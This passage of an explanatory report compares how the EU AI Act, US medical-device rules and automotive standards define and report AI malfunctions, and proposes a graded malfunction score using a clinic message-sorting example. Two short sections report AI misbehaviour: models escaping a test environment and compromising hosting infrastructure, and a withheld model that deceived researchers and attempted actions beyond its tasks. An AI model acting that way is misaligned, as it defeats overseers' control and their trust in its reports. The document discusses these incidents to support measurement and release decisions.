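- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a system as malfunctioning if one of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications and "significant drops in accuracy". The word "significant" is the only sign that malfunction might come in degrees, and the draft gives no figure for it.

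The draft describes harm much more precisely. Property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, for example, and a disruption is irreversible if a power substation would take years to replace. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the amended text, also depend on the harm. A provider normally has 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was part of a breach of EU law affecting several countries. The deadlines don't strictly follow severity, since a provider has longer to report a death than a disrupted power grid.

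A system that sorts emergency calls could therefore lose half its accuracy without causing a serious incident, as long as dispatchers caught every mistake. But a single wrong answer that led to a death would have to be reported.

The degree of malfunction can still matter when deciding what caused the harm. Under the draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. Suppose a provider promised that its system would recognise 96 of every 100 life-threatening calls, and it recognises 90. The promise allowed for four of the ten misses, and the other six are due to the shortfall. If a caller dies after a missed call, the chance that the shortfall caused the miss is about 60%, assuming the missed calls are alike. If the system recognises 93, three of the seven misses are due to the shortfall, and the chance is about 43%. The size of the shortfall then decides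 whether it counts as a probable cause. However, the Commission also lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions. On that reading, each missed call is a malfunction in itself, and the promised rate is irrelevant.

Sources also disagree about when the duty to report begins. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. The sections that classify and set requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and machinery. The duty to report is in Article 73, which is not in the postponed sections, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including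 performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* treats it as already in force. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead gives the two later dates.

The wording supports Digital Policy Alert, but the bank's dates may matter more in practice because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The Commission's final guidance was due by August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in July 2026 that it had not appeared.

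A separate reporting duty covers the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

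### Medical devices in the United States

American manufacturers of medical devices have had to report malfunctions for decades. Under 21 C.F.R. § 803.3, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include "all claims made in the labeling for the device", so a device that performs worse than its labeling claims has malfunctioned.

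The definition sets no minimum size for a shortfall. A related rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, explicitly counts any deviation from the specifications as a "device failure". Whether a malfunction has to be reported depends on what could happen if it recurred. UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from a university hospital in Texas, treats a malfunction as reportable if, for example, the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is "not remote". An American manufacturer may therefore have to report a malfunction that has not hurt anyone, whereas Article 73 applies only after harm has occurred.

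The same definition covers devices that use AI but is harder to apply to them. Suppose a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans is labeled as finding 94% of bleeds. When it misses one, it has not clearly broken its specification, because the label implies that it will miss six in a hundred. But one could also argue that the program was intended to find that bleed and failed. Counting every miss as a malfunction would mean that a program performing exactly as labeled malfunctions regularly. If single misses do not count, a fall from 94% to 88% is a malfunction that a hospital would notice only by checking the results of many scans.

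European rules for medical devices are better suited to reporting a slow decline, because their definition of an incident includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device. These rules still cover deaths and injuries involving medical AI, and providers of such devices use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have separate standards for parts that break and parts that were never good enough. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken wire or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from A to D. At level D, a common target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure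 per 100 million hours of operation. The standard grades hazards and limits how often failures occur, but it does not grade how far a failing part falls short.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a low sun may dazzle a camera, or a detector may fail to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. Developers look for these conditions, set criteria for how much risk is acceptable and test whether the vehicle meets them. They may have to measure a detector's error rate, but the standard has no general scale for how insufficient a detector is.

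This division is similar but not identical to the one between a defect and a contextual dysfunction. A detector with a damaged file has a fault, and one that performs worse under new street lighting has an insufficiency. But a detector that has always been bad at night also has an insufficiency, even though neither its weights nor its surroundings have changed. ISO 21448 can therefore cover failures that a standard based on the detector's own history would miss.

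Some faults in learned components are hard to classify. If a detector misses cyclists because its training images were mislabelled, one could call the fault a development error or an insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers both errors in an AI system and inadequate outputs, so developers need not decide between the two before they act. They can set measurable performance requirements, but there is no common measure of malfunction.

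| Rule | What counts as falling short | Is the shortfall graded? | Is the harm graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the draft guidance | Not performing as intended or as documented | No, apart from the word "significant" | Yes, by thresholds and deadlines |
| US medical-device rule | Missing any specification or not performing as intended | No | Yes, by whether a recurrence could kill or seriously injure |
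| ISO 26262 | A fault that leads to a failure | No, though the standard limits how often some failures occur | Yes, together with exposure and control |
| ISO 21448 | An insufficiency without a fault | Not on a general scale, though developers set criteria for risk | Yes, when judging hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors or insufficient outputs in an AI system | Only through requirements that developers choose | Yes, through the other two standards |

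### What a graded report would contain

A company could add a graded report on a component to whatever these rules require. The main figure would be M, the share of the component's expected benefit that is missing, but readers would learn little from it without knowing the choices made in calculating it.

Imagine a clinic whose patients send messages through a website. A learned module sorts the messages into four queues: urgent symptoms, prescriptions, appointments and bills. Staff read the urgent queue at once and the others the next morning. When the clinic installed the module, patients typed all their messages. It has since begun to accept voicemail, which another program turns into text. A report on the module might look like this:

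| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Component | Message-sorting module, the version now in use, unchanged since installation |
| Function | Putting each message in the right queue |
| Source of the standard | The maker's contract with the clinic, signed before the test |
| Situations tested | 1,000 messages from different patients: 500 typed and 500 from voicemail, as in current use, with equal numbers for each queue |
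| Reference level | 97% correct, as the contract promises |
| Baseline level | 25% correct, from choosing a queue at random |
| Performance | 82.6% correct: 467 typed messages and 359 from voicemail |
| Malfunction score | 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Share due to changed surroundings | 0.15 of the 0.20, due to voicemail |
| Severity | 20 of the 250 urgent messages went to the wrong queue, where a delay could cause serious harm |
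| Effect on the whole system | A nurse who checks the other queues each afternoon found 18 of the 20, so two would have waited overnight |

The score comes from the reference level, the performance and the baseline:

M = (0.970 − 0.826)/(0.970 − 0.250) = 0.144/0.720 = 0.20.

On typed messages alone, the module is right 93.4% of the time and M is 0.05. The other 0.15 comes from voicemail, assuming that typed messages have not changed since installation. Better transcription might therefore remove most of the shortfall, but the maker would still have to explain why the module falls short of its promised performance on typed messages, which it was built to handle.

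The test used the same number of messages for each queue, but the clinic probably gets far more messages about appointments than about urgent symptoms. The clinic would need a second figure, weighted by each queue's actual share of messages, to estimate how many messages staff will have to move.

The version matters because companies often update their models after a failure. If the maker retrained the module before testing it, the score would be for a different component from the one that failed. Under Article 73, a provider must similarly inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later evaluation of what caused the incident.

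The last entry, two urgent messages out of 250, is 0.8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If the clinic wants fewer than 1% of urgent messages to wait overnight, it does not yet know whether it meets that limit. The 1,000 messages were enough to estimate M fairly precisely, but the clinic needs to test many more urgent ones to check the overnight limit.

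### From scores to decisions

A regulator deciding whether a company broke the law, or a company deciding whether to release a model, has to reach a yes-or-no answer. They can still base that answer on a measurement of degree, as a doctor does when using an exact ejection fraction to decide whether to treat a patient. Regulators could set a limit on M, or on the rate of a particular dangerous error, and require action above it. Where to set the limit is a policy decision, like deciding when a weak heart counts as dysfunctional.

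OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

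Such tests usually measure how often a model misbehaves, so their results come in degrees. OpenAI had to use them to decide whether to release the model or hold it back. The word "quite" suggests that the model came close, but the decision alone does not show whether it narrowly missed one standard or several, or whether it did worse than the model already on sale. A graded report would list each kind of misbehaviour with its rate, the company's limit and the rate for the model already on sale. With that report, OpenAI could have made the same decision, and outsiders could have judged whether the limits were sensible.

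Such a decision should not depend on one average, because following instructions well could then offset more frequent deception. The limits may also need to change with a model's abilities. According to Gangwar, people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A model that works alone for longer can do more damage before anyone stops it, so a rate of unauthorised actions that is acceptable in a less independent model may be too high for it.

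Measuring takes time, but some reports are due within two days. The AI Act lets providers send an incomplete report first and complete it later. A company could report a serious incident and add the score after testing.

### Other objections

A company may worry that a graded report will be used against it. In the clinic's case, M is 0.05 even for typed messages. That is a malfunction under a definition like the American one for medical devices, which sets no minimum shortfall. A company that never ran the test would have no such figure in its files, so companies have an incentive not to measure. The incentive would be stronger if they had to report every small shortfall. Regulators could weaken it by requiring the test but asking for a report only when the shortfall exceeds a limit. The Commission similarly restricts reports to serious incidents, because authorities would otherwise receive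 information on many incidents that need no action.

A score of 0.20 also looks more exact than it is. The interval of 0.17 to 0.23 covers only the chance variation in which messages were in the test, not the choice of standard or the mix of messages. M would be 0.16 if the standard were the module's own 93.4% on typed messages, and 0.22 if the clinic needed 99%. With the promised 97% as the standard, M would rise to 0.29 if four messages in five came from voicemail. It is therefore more honest to say that the module has lost about a fifth of its benefit, and to show how the figure changes with the main choices. A word like "moderate" would be no more certain, because someone would have to make the same choices to decide whether it applies.

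Makers also have a reason to promise too little. If the contract had promised only 85%, M would be 0.024/0.60, or 0.04, and the same module would look almost perfect. The draft guidance on the AI Act has this weakness too, because the provider writes the documentation that helps to set the standard. Under the American rule, companies are held to the accuracy they advertise, so those that want to advertise high accuracy have a reason not to promise too little. This incentive is strongest when buyers compare products, and weaker when a component has no competitors or its maker doesn't sell it separately.

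A report can limit the problem by stating the performance and the baseline as well as M. The clinic can then recalculate the score with its own reference level. The report should also record whether the parties chose the standard before they saw the results. Neither measure helps if the maker chooses easy test messages, so the clinic or an independent tester should choose the messages.

Finally, a small malfunction in a part can matter a great deal to the whole system. The clinic's module has the same M of 0.20 whether its mistakes concern bills or chest pains, and whether or not anybody checks its work. If the nurse who checks the other queues went on leave and nobody took over, M would stay the same, but 20 of the 250 urgent messages would wait overnight instead of two. The entry for the whole system therefore has to be updated whenever the people or safeguards around a component change,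 even if the component itself does not.
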